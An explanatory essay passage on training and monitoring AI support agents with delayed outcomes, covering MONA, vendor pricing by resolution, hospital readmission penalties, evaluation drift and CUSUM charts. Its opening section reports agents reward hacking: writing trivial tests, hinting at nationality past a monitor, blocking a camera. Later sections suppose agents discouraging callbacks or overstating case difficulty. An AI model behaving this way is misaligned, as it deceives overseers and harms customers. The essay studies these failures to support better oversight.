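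Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*, because the scheme works only if several actions combine. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it because the program chooses each action to maximise the whole return, including rewards that come much later. MONA chooses each action to maximise only

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ),

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only steps that look useful to the overseer. Deleting a phone number would earn approval only if the overseer saw a good reason for it, and the missing callback would add nothing.

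The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both in the first two.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote trivial tests and poor programs that passed them | Wrote programs that did better on hidden tests |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide using only the rewritten text | Hinted at the nationality through the tone of the text | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
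| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera with one box and scored with both | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent therefore had a strong incentive to convey the nationality. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an otherwise identical English applicant's, without mentioning where either came from. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this.

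The researchers also tested whether MONA's overseer could use outcomes, by replacing its judgement with the result that a fixed copy of the model reached when it finished the task. The hidden hints returned, because the copy responded to the tone and the agent earned approval for it. An organisation that based its approvals on later callbacks would therefore lose much of MONA's protection.

The first two tasks have only two steps, and the third is a toy grid. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to begin as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they can't show how often a deployed agent would discover such a scheme.

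### Supervising steps or results

MONA builds on an older argument for rewarding how an AI system works, not only its results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that people can check a system's steps even when a task's outcomes are slow to arrive or easy to manipulate.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea on school mathematics in the same year. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on individual steps. But models needed feedback on the steps, or from a model that imitated such feedback, to avoid reaching right answers through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained models to choose among many attempted solutions to harder problems. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained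 on final answers.

This approach suits mathematics because an expert can check each step. It can fail when the steps affect one another, as in SMB Bench, where rewarding good individual orders lowered the wholesaler's profit.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop an agent from fooling the overseer with a single action, such as a false message that a refund has gone through. An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

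Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight can correct flattery, which takes one step, but can encourage schemes that take several steps. For future systems that surpass people, they would rather rely on foresight and find other ways to detect flattery.

The two methods address different failures, so the choice between them should depend on what the overseer can see and what the agent can change. An overseer who can check the payment ledger can catch a false refund message without waiting for a callback. Hindsight helps more with bad advice, which may look fine until the customer acts on it. Hindsight is also safer for a chatbot that only answers questions than for an agent that can edit the records used to score it.

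### Hospitals that lose money when patients return

Economists have studied a similar problem in human work. Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

α = (B₁ − dB₂) / (1 + rσ²k).

Here *B₁* is the value to the employer of extra measured work, *B₂* is the value of extra unmeasured work, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the denominator, σ² is the noise in the measure, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *k* reflects how quickly extra measured work becomes burdensome.

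Suppose an extra hour spent preventing callbacks is worth $30 to the shop, and an hour spent getting advice right is worth $40. If each hour on callbacks takes half an hour from advice, the formula's numerator is $10. If it takes a full hour, the numerator is −$10, and the shop shouldn't pay a bonus for preventing callbacks. A fixed wage works better, provided employees will do some of both tasks without a bonus. Risk aversion doesn't apply to a model in training as it does to people, but a reward for one task can still draw the model away from another.

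US hospitals provide the best-known large test of a penalty for late outcomes. Since October 2012, Medicare has reduced its payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of discharge. The maximum penalty was initially 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and later rose to 3%. The program first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

Zuckerman and colleagues, in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016), compared these conditions with others that the penalty didn't cover.

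| | 2007 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions, covered conditions | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Readmissions, other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Observation stays, covered conditions | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Observation stays, other conditions | 2.5% | 4.2% |

An *observation stay* is hospital care that doesn't count as an admission, so a hospital could avoid a penalty by observing a returning patient instead of admitting them. For the covered conditions, observation stays rose by 2.1 points while readmissions fell by 3.7. But observation stays also became more common for other conditions, and the hospitals that increased them most didn't have larger falls in readmissions. Relabelling readmissions as observation stays therefore probably doesn't explain most of the decline.

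A change in record-keeping explains more of the fall in readmission rates. Medicare adjusts the rates for how ill each hospital's patients are, and around 2011 it began accepting more diagnoses per patient on electronic claims. Hospitals could then list more diagnoses without cheating, and as they did, their patients looked sicker and their adjusted rates fell. Ody and colleagues (2019) estimate that this accounts for about half of the fall in adjusted rates for the covered conditions.

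Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) compares hospitals that the readmission penalty affected to different degrees, and finds that the penalty reduced readmissions. Gupta attributes about half of the decline to better care and the rest to hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. Deaths from heart attacks also fell.

Researchers disagree about the effect on other deaths. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths in the month after discharge rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia. Khera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after heart failure were already rising and that the trend didn't change when the programme was announced or began. The question is hard to settle because the penalty reached most hospitals at once, leaving few comparable hospitals without it. A company that starts rewarding an agent for few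 callbacks can avoid this problem by keeping a random group of cases under the old reward.

### Support agents sold by the resolution

Several vendors now charge for a support agent only when it resolves a case. HubSpot moved to $0.50 per resolved conversation in April 2026 (Fisher, 2026, *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution*). Salesforce charges $2 for its Help Agent, and Intercom, since renamed Fin after its agent, charges $0.99. In June 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion.

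The definitions behind this pricing rely mostly on what happens in the chat, although it sounds like payment for a late outcome. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a Salesforce executive explained to Martin when the company counts a case as resolved. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback can't be explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without asking for a person or give explicitly positive feedback. If the customer goes quiet, Salesforce counts the case as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. When asked about customers who close the tab and go to a competitor, the executive said Salesforce can't see why they left.

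Sher confirms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Fin's assumed resolutions include cases where a frustrated customer leaves. Fin also counts a resolution when a customer asks for a person but stops replying at the point where the business has set Fin to collect information before a transfer. However, Fin refunds the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. The refund has no deadline and applies even in a later billing period.

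The table applies these rules to 1,000 refund chats that all end pleasantly, although 100 of the refunds fail. As before, 60 customers call back, after ten days on average, and 40% of them use the original conversation. The figures assume that only messages in that conversation affect the bill.

| Vendor | When silence counts as a resolution | Cases billed |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | After two hours | 1,000 |
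| Zendesk | After 72 hours, if a language model approves the chat | 994 |
| Fin | When the customer leaves, unless they return | 976 |

Only 900 refunds succeeded. Fin's rule comes closest to that count, but a failed refund still costs the vendor only about 21 cents on average. If each failure costs the shop $8 in staff time, a check that prevents failures for $1 each would be well worth it, but the vendor wouldn't recover that $1 through the bill. The risk of losing the shop as a customer gives the vendor a stronger reason to add the check, but only if the shop discovers the failures.

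A vendor can also define a resolution differently in its bill and in its performance report. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the reported resolution rate now includes "contained" resolutions, in which nobody asked for more help but the language model didn't confirm success. Zendesk bills only for the confirmed ones. If an agent has 500 confirmed and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, its reported rate rises from 50% to 65% without any change in its work. Zendesk recalculated up to two years of past data the same way, so the trend remains consistent at a higher level.

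### Designing the reward

The simplest change is to delay payment. If the shop pays 30 days after each refund chat, and only if the customer hasn't called back about it, 95% of callbacks will have arrived by then. At 10% annual interest, waiting that long for $0.99 costs the vendor less than one cent. Deciding which contacts count is harder. In the earlier example, 5.7% of customers call back about the same issue within 30 days, but 14.7% contact the shop for any reason, so a vendor could reasonably refuse terms under which any contact forfeits its fee.

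Under a *clawback*, the shop pays the vendor immediately and takes the money back if the case goes wrong. This creates nearly the same incentive as delayed payment, but the shop may have difficulty recovering the money once the contract has ended. Both arrangements fail if the customer calls too late or not at all. The table shows whether the vendor keeps its fee when a refund has failed.

| Payment rule | Customer calls on day 11 | Customer calls on day 40 | Customer never calls |
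|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours of silence | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 30-day delay or clawback | Loses it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Payment ledger must show the refund | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |

The shop could raise the penalty to account for unreported failures. If a failure costs $8 and the shop records 54% of them as callbacks, a penalty of about $15 per callback makes the vendor bear the full cost on average. But a higher penalty also increases what the vendor saves by discouraging callbacks. Discouraging one saves it $15, while preventing a failure saves it $8 on average, so it may put more effort into discouraging callbacks than into preventing failures.

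Random checks don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on the customer. For refunds, the shop can check every case against the ledger. For advice, an employee could review 50 of each week's 1,000 cases, with a penalty of $160 for each serious mistake found. If 100 of the 1,000 cases contain such mistakes, the vendor will pay $800 a week on average, but chance could make one week's bill as low as about $160 or as high as about $1,440. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, that noise is a reason for a smaller penalty. Averaging the results over a quarter would reduce the noise considerably.

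Combining several measures can help, but adding up the scores can leave an exploit intact. Suppose the shop gives one point for each callback avoided within a week and one for each refund that reaches the customer. If the agent tells customers to wait thirty days, the week's callbacks might fall from 30 to 5, and the agent would gain 25 points even though no more refunds had gone through. It would gain no points this way if the shop gave credit for fewer callbacks only when the ledger also showed fewer failures. Judging from the hospital programme, it may also help to track places where the problem might reappear, such as observation stays for patients or calls to another department for the shop's customers.

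An agent can also learn from late outcomes without a numerical reward. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) left the underlying model unchanged and had the agent write a short rule after each case that it could look up later. The agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking tasks four times. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it saw the correct actions after a failure.

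The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The feedback was always accurate and arrived right after each attempt, but real callbacks are late and often misleading, so the gains in a live shop would probably be smaller. The agent could also learn the same tricks as a trained one, but an employee could find and delete a written rule to tell customers to wait thirty days, whereas a habit stored in a model's weights is much harder to find.

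The most cautious design keeps late outcomes for audits and trains the agent on things the shop can check at the time, such as the payment ledger. The agent then learns from later faults only after people investigate them and change its instructions or training. In return, the shop keeps a measure that training hasn't taught the agent to influence. The measure becomes less independent if the shop uses callbacks to choose among many versions of the agent, because this can favour versions that discourage calls, just as choosing by ratings can favour versions that make false promises.

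## Can late outcomes keep up with an agent that keeps changing?

Late outcomes take time to arrive, and by then the shop may have replaced the agent version they describe. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new version has raised callbacks from 6% to 7%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. For each version, it needs about

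n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two callback rates. Here that is 7.85 × 0.1215/0.0001, or about 9,500. At 1,000 cases a week, the new version needs nine to ten weeks to handle that many, and the last of them need another 30 days for their callbacks to arrive. Larger changes are easier to detect.

| Callbacks rise from 6% to | Cases needed per version | Weeks until the result |
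|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9,500 | 14 |
| 8% | 2,550 | 7 |
| 10% | 720 | 5 |
| 12% | 350 | 4.6 |

The shop spends most of this time collecting cases when the change is small, and waiting for callbacks when it is large. The table assumes the shop already has enough cases from the old version. If the shop instead splits cases equally between the two versions, detecting a rise to 7% takes about 23 weeks.

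A shop that replaces its agent every two weeks gets only 2,000 cases per version, so it could reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 8.3%. If it released a version every five hours, as Cursor can, each version would close about 30 cases, and about two of those customers would call back.

Counting callbacks for seven days instead of 30 doesn't solve the problem. It saves 23 days of waiting, but only half of the callbacks arrive in the first seven days, so the difference between the versions is half as large. The shop would need about 20,000 cases per version, which would take ten more weeks to collect.

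### An interviewing agent over five months

An agent's performance can also change between releases. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruiting company micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, usually about two weeks apart. They rated nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. The study averages the nine ratings into an index measured in standard deviations.

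Two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on average. The stricter one joined in May and lowered the raw average just as the agent was improving, so the raw scores showed almost no trend. To correct for this, Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of three parts:

score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise.

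Both reviewers worked on nine of the batches. They reviewed the same agent within each batch, so the researchers could estimate the difference in their severity and remove it. The corrected index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. Scores from the one reviewer who worked on every batch show a similar rise.

Shifting all of the stricter reviewer's scores by the same amount would not have worked, because that reviewer gave much lower marks for delays but reported critical failures in only 2.0% of interviews, compared with the other's 5.0%. The corrected rate of critical failures also moved differently from the index, rising from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May and then falling to 2.5% in August, although some of these failures may have been faults in the recordings. A company that scores its agent with a language model has the same problem whenever it changes that model.

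Zhang and Esposito then estimated how long a batch of scores stays useful. Let *q* be the variance of the agent's weekly movement that the company's log of releases doesn't explain, and let *P* be the variance of the estimate just after a batch. After *s* weeks without new scores, the variance of the estimate is

P + qs.

The unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, so *q* was about 0.0074, and *P* was about 0.003. The largest change in the index around any release was 0.20. The uncertainty reached that size after (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074 weeks, or about five. By then, the company could no longer tell whether its agent had changed by as much as it did around that release.

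The five-week figure is rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes steady drift, while the index moved in a few jumps. The largest jump came in late May, about seven weeks after the most recent release. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code, the vendor may have updated a model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have changed. Software jobs, for example, rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

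If the refund agent drifted this quickly, more than four of the five weeks would pass before a 30-day callback window closed and the shop could count the result.

### How often to evaluate

Frequent evaluation costs more, but infrequent evaluation means acting on older evidence. Suppose each batch costs *c* and the company evaluates every *h* weeks, so it spends *c/h* a week. Between batches, drift adds an average of *qh*/2 to the variance of the estimate. If each unit of variance costs the company *κ* a week in worse decisions, the total weekly cost that depends on the schedule is

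c/h + κqh/2.

This is lowest when c/h² = κq/2, which gives Zhang and Esposito's rule:

h = √(2c/(κq)).

If a batch costs $4,000 and acting on an estimate that is off by 0.2 standard deviations costs $2,000 a week, then *κ* is $2,000/0.2², or $50,000. With Zara's *q*, the company should then evaluate about every four and a half weeks, or twice as often if *q* were four times as large. Zhang and Esposito had no figure for *κ*, so they did not calculate the best interval for Zara.

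The rule assumes that the company can act on what it learns and that the noise in one batch is small compared with the drift between batches. The second assumption could easily fail for callbacks. With 1,000 cases, chance alone gives the callback rate a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points. If the true rate typically moves by 0.2 points a week, most of the change from one week's figure to the next is due to chance.

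The rule also assumes that each batch reflects the agent as it is now. If results arrive *L* weeks late, the delay adds *κqL* to the weekly cost, however often the agent is evaluated. In the example, a 30-day delay adds about $1,600 a week. Finding a faster signal can reduce that cost.

### Did evaluating the agent improve it?

Micro1's support tickets also suggest that Zara improved. From May to September, the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the ratio of interview tickets to estimated interviews fell by about 7% a month. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but technical tickets and interviews both grew faster. Like the shop's comparison of refund and parcel complaints, the first ratio would mislead if applicants became more or less willing to complain about interviews in particular.

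The agreement between scores and tickets is good evidence about the direction of change, but it doesn't show that evaluation caused the improvement. The company evaluated Zara throughout, so there was no period or group without evaluation to compare. Engineers also didn't record which findings prompted which changes. About 63% of their code changes came within a week after reviewers finished half of a batch, compared with an expected 67% if the timing were random. However, a simulation showed that this comparison would often miss a real effect.

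Reviewers produced new findings about every two weeks, but only three of the company's releases changed the live agent's behaviour. Evaluation helps only if someone acts on it, so faster repairs might have helped Zara more than further scoring. To measure the value of evaluation, Zhang and Esposito recommend recording which finding led to each change and varying how much the company evaluates over time.

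### Charts that update with every case

A shop can check for a problem before it has 9,500 cases. But if it repeats an ordinary test often enough, even a steady agent will eventually appear to have got worse. Factories and hospitals instead use a *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum), which adds up evidence case by case and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

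Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the method to surgery, where some patients are much more likely to die than others. After each patient, the total becomes

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ),

where *Xₜ* is the total after patient *t* and *Wₜ* is that patient's score. If *p* is the predicted risk of death and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds, the score is

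- ln[2/(1 + p)] if the patient dies
- ln[1/(1 + p)] if the patient survives.

A death therefore raises the total more if the patient was at low risk. The table shows an invented run of five patients, using scores from the paper.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | Survives | −0.024 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | Dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 54% | Survives | −0.43 | 0.24 |
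| 4 | 54% | Dies | +0.26 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.5% | Dies | +0.67 | 1.17 |

The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.5. At the heart-surgery centre that Steiner and colleagues studied, this would produce a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the alarm would come after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up actual deaths minus expected deaths, set to the same false-alarm rate, would take 485 patients.

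A CUSUM chart's running total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) simulated six deaths in a row after 93 patients with a normal death rate. At patient 100, all of the CUSUM charts were over their limit, compared with 32% of charts of a popular alternative type that lets earlier good results offset later deaths.

Without risk adjustment, the heart-surgery centre's chart wrongly suggested that trainee surgeons were better than their colleagues and that one experienced surgeon was worse. The trainees had easier patients. A shop that gives its agent the easy refunds would need the same adjustment, based on facts recorded before the agent acts. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons could make themselves look better by overstating how ill their patients were. An agent that writes its own case notes could similarly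 overstate how hard its cases were.

For the refund shop, a chart designed to detect a rise from 6% to 7%, with one false alarm a year on average, would need an average of about 3,400 cases after the rise to detect it. Much of the reduction from the 9,500 cases comes from treating the old rate of 6% as known. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If one payment outage causes 50 callbacks, the chart will probably raise an alarm even though the agent hasn't changed.

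A CUSUM chart can continue across a series of releases, which suits an agent that keeps changing. However, *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* warns that a different mix of patients can change how often false alarms occur, and notes that the usual remedy is to recalibrate the limit regularly. The shop should recalibrate its limit too if a new version starts taking harder cases.

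### Comparing many versions at once

A *funnel plot* compares hospitals, or agent versions, of different sizes. The vertical position of each point is the number of bad outcomes divided by the number expected, and the horizontal position reflects how much data there is. The limits for a point with *E* expected events and variance *V* are usually

1 ± 1.96√V/E.

The plot's limits narrow as the amount of data grows, which gives it a funnel shape. Suppose two versions both have a callback rate of 8% where 6% is expected, a ratio of 1.33. If one version has 200 cases, its upper limit is 1.55, so its ratio is within the range expected by chance. If the other has 2,000 cases, its upper limit is 1.17, so its ratio is above that range. If the shop plots 20 equally good versions, about one will fall outside the limits by chance.

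Funnel plots can be slow to show a decline. Steiner and Woodall point out that these plots combine results over a chosen period, so good months at the start can hide bad ones at the end.

### What the charts would have caught

A public inquiry examined deaths after children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital. Between 1991 and 1995, 43 children under one died there within 30 days of open-heart surgery, while the results of other specialist centres suggested about 24 deaths. A funnel plot would have shown Bristol's ratio of actual to expected deaths as 1.8, well above the upper limit of about 1.4, but only after several years of deaths had accumulated. Allowing for ordinary differences between hospitals weakens the evidence, giving a plausible range of 2 to 32 extra deaths.

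In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) tested a running chart, closely related to the CUSUM, on the Bristol records. They found that it could have signalled a problem earlier, once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was available for comparison.

They also applied it to Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. The alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on which doctors they compared Shipman with. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, call the 1985 date theoretical because nobody had death rates for individual family doctors' patients. Even an alarm at the end of 1985 would have come after more than 60 murders.

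Spiegelhalter and Best also describe a trial of CUSUM charts on records of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts to decide where to investigate, and warn against treating an alarm as proof of wrongdoing.

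### Cases that are still open to callbacks

The simplest way to handle incomplete follow-up is to wait. As *The STRAND Chart* explains, the standard surgical CUSUM adds each patient only after a fixed period, such as 30 days. A refund chart built this way would always be at least 30 days behind the agent.

Newer charts use events as they happen. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes one by Biswas and Kalbfleisch. If the shop used it to look for a doubling of the callback rate, each callback would add 0.69 to a running total, which would fall by 1 for every callback expected in the meantime, but never below zero. Recent cases count toward the expected number only for the days the shop has observed them. In *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), Gomon, Putter and colleagues developed a version that doesn't require choosing the size of the increase in advance.

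*Benchmarking survival outcomes* (Putter, Eikema and colleagues, 2022) corrects funnel plots in a similar way, by calculating how many deaths each hospital should have recorded given how long it followed its patients. Suppose half of a version's 1,000 refund cases are 30 days old and half are seven days old. At the old version's rate, the shop would expect 28.5 callbacks from the first half and 15.1 from the second, or 43.6 in total. If it has seen 40, the ratio is 0.92. Dividing instead by the 57 callbacks expected once all 1,000 cases are 30 days old would give 0.70 and make the version look much better than it is.

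Like the other corrections for missing outcomes, these fail if a new version persuades customers to wait longer before calling.

### An audit that can keep up

Before each release, the shop should write down which contacts count as callbacks, how long it will count them, and how large an increase would make it withdraw the version. Otherwise it can choose whichever window and matching rule make the new version look best.

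Every case then needs a record of the agent version that handled it. If the shop replaces its agent and looks at the callbacks arriving a week later, half of them will concern cases the previous version closed. The record should include the agent's instructions, tools and settings, and a dated copy of the model, because a vendor can change a model without changing its name. It should also state when the version began serving customers. Zhang and Esposito had only the dates of code changes and had to assume that each took effect immediately.

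The old and new versions should run side by side on randomly assigned cases, so that a holiday or a slow bank affects both. Human scoring needs similar controls. Zhang and Esposito recommend that two reviewers score part of each batch and that at least one reviewer work on every batch. Their results also support keeping an overall rating alongside detailed checklists. When an unreleased version of Zara got worse in early summer, the average overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but most checklist scores hardly moved.

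Few versions will run long enough to give a precise result on their own, so the shop can pool data across versions. Suppose the previous version's callback rate was 6%, and the new one has 8% after 1,000 cases whose callbacks have all arrived. A reasonable estimate for the new version is

6% + w × (8% − 6%), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here *τ* is how much releases usually change the rate, and *s* is the chance variation in the new figure, about 0.75 points. If releases usually change the rate by 1 point, *w* is 0.64 and the estimate is 7.3%. If they usually change it by half a point, the estimate is 6.6%. Pooling reduces false alarms but also makes an unusually bad release look more ordinary, so the shop should report the unpooled figure too.

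The shop can also pool its comparisons to judge its whole release process. Suppose it tests ten releases in a row, each with 1,000 cases for the new version and 1,000 for the old. The difference in callback rates for each release has a standard error of about 1.1 points, too large to detect a one-point rise reliably. The average difference across all ten has a standard error of 0.34 points, so the shop would probably detect it if its releases were raising callbacks by one point on average. Such a rise could show that its tests before release are too weak, even if none of the versions compared is still in use.

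Early signals can be used to flag possible problems, and late outcomes to confirm or correct those warnings. The payment ledger is an especially useful early signal. In the earlier example, a rise in callbacks from 6% to 7% would correspond to a rise in failed refunds from 10% to about 11.9%. The shop could detect that rise in failed refunds with about 4,300 cases per version, without waiting 30 days.

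| When | What the shop checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| From the first day | Every refund against the payment ledger | Stop the release |
| During the first weeks | A CUSUM of callbacks, adjusted for the age of each case | Pause the release and investigate |
| After 30 days | Callbacks for the old and new versions | Withdraw the version or fix its successor |
| Every few months | Pooled comparisons and a random sample of silent cases | Change how it tests releases |

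A version's 30-day result can still matter after the shop retires that version, because the next version may contain the same faulty instruction. The result also shows whether the early signals still predict late outcomes. If 30-day callbacks rise while ledger errors and early callbacks stay flat, the shop needs new early signals.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires *post-market monitoring*, the continued checking of a product after it goes on sale, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must also have a written monitoring plan and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

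A July 2026 amendment changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

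The amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act's general start date is still August 2, 2026. But the classification of high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must monitor apply later, so the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

An agent that interviews job applicants in the EU could well be high-risk, while the refund agent probably isn't. Article 72 sets no minimum sample size or observation window, so a provider's monitoring plan could miss a rise in failures from 6% to 7%. The monitoring duty falls on the provider, but the organisation using the agent usually holds the records of complaints, reversals and repeat contacts. The article allows that organisation to share its records but doesn't clearly require it to, so a provider that wants to monitor late outcomes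 should secure access in its contract.
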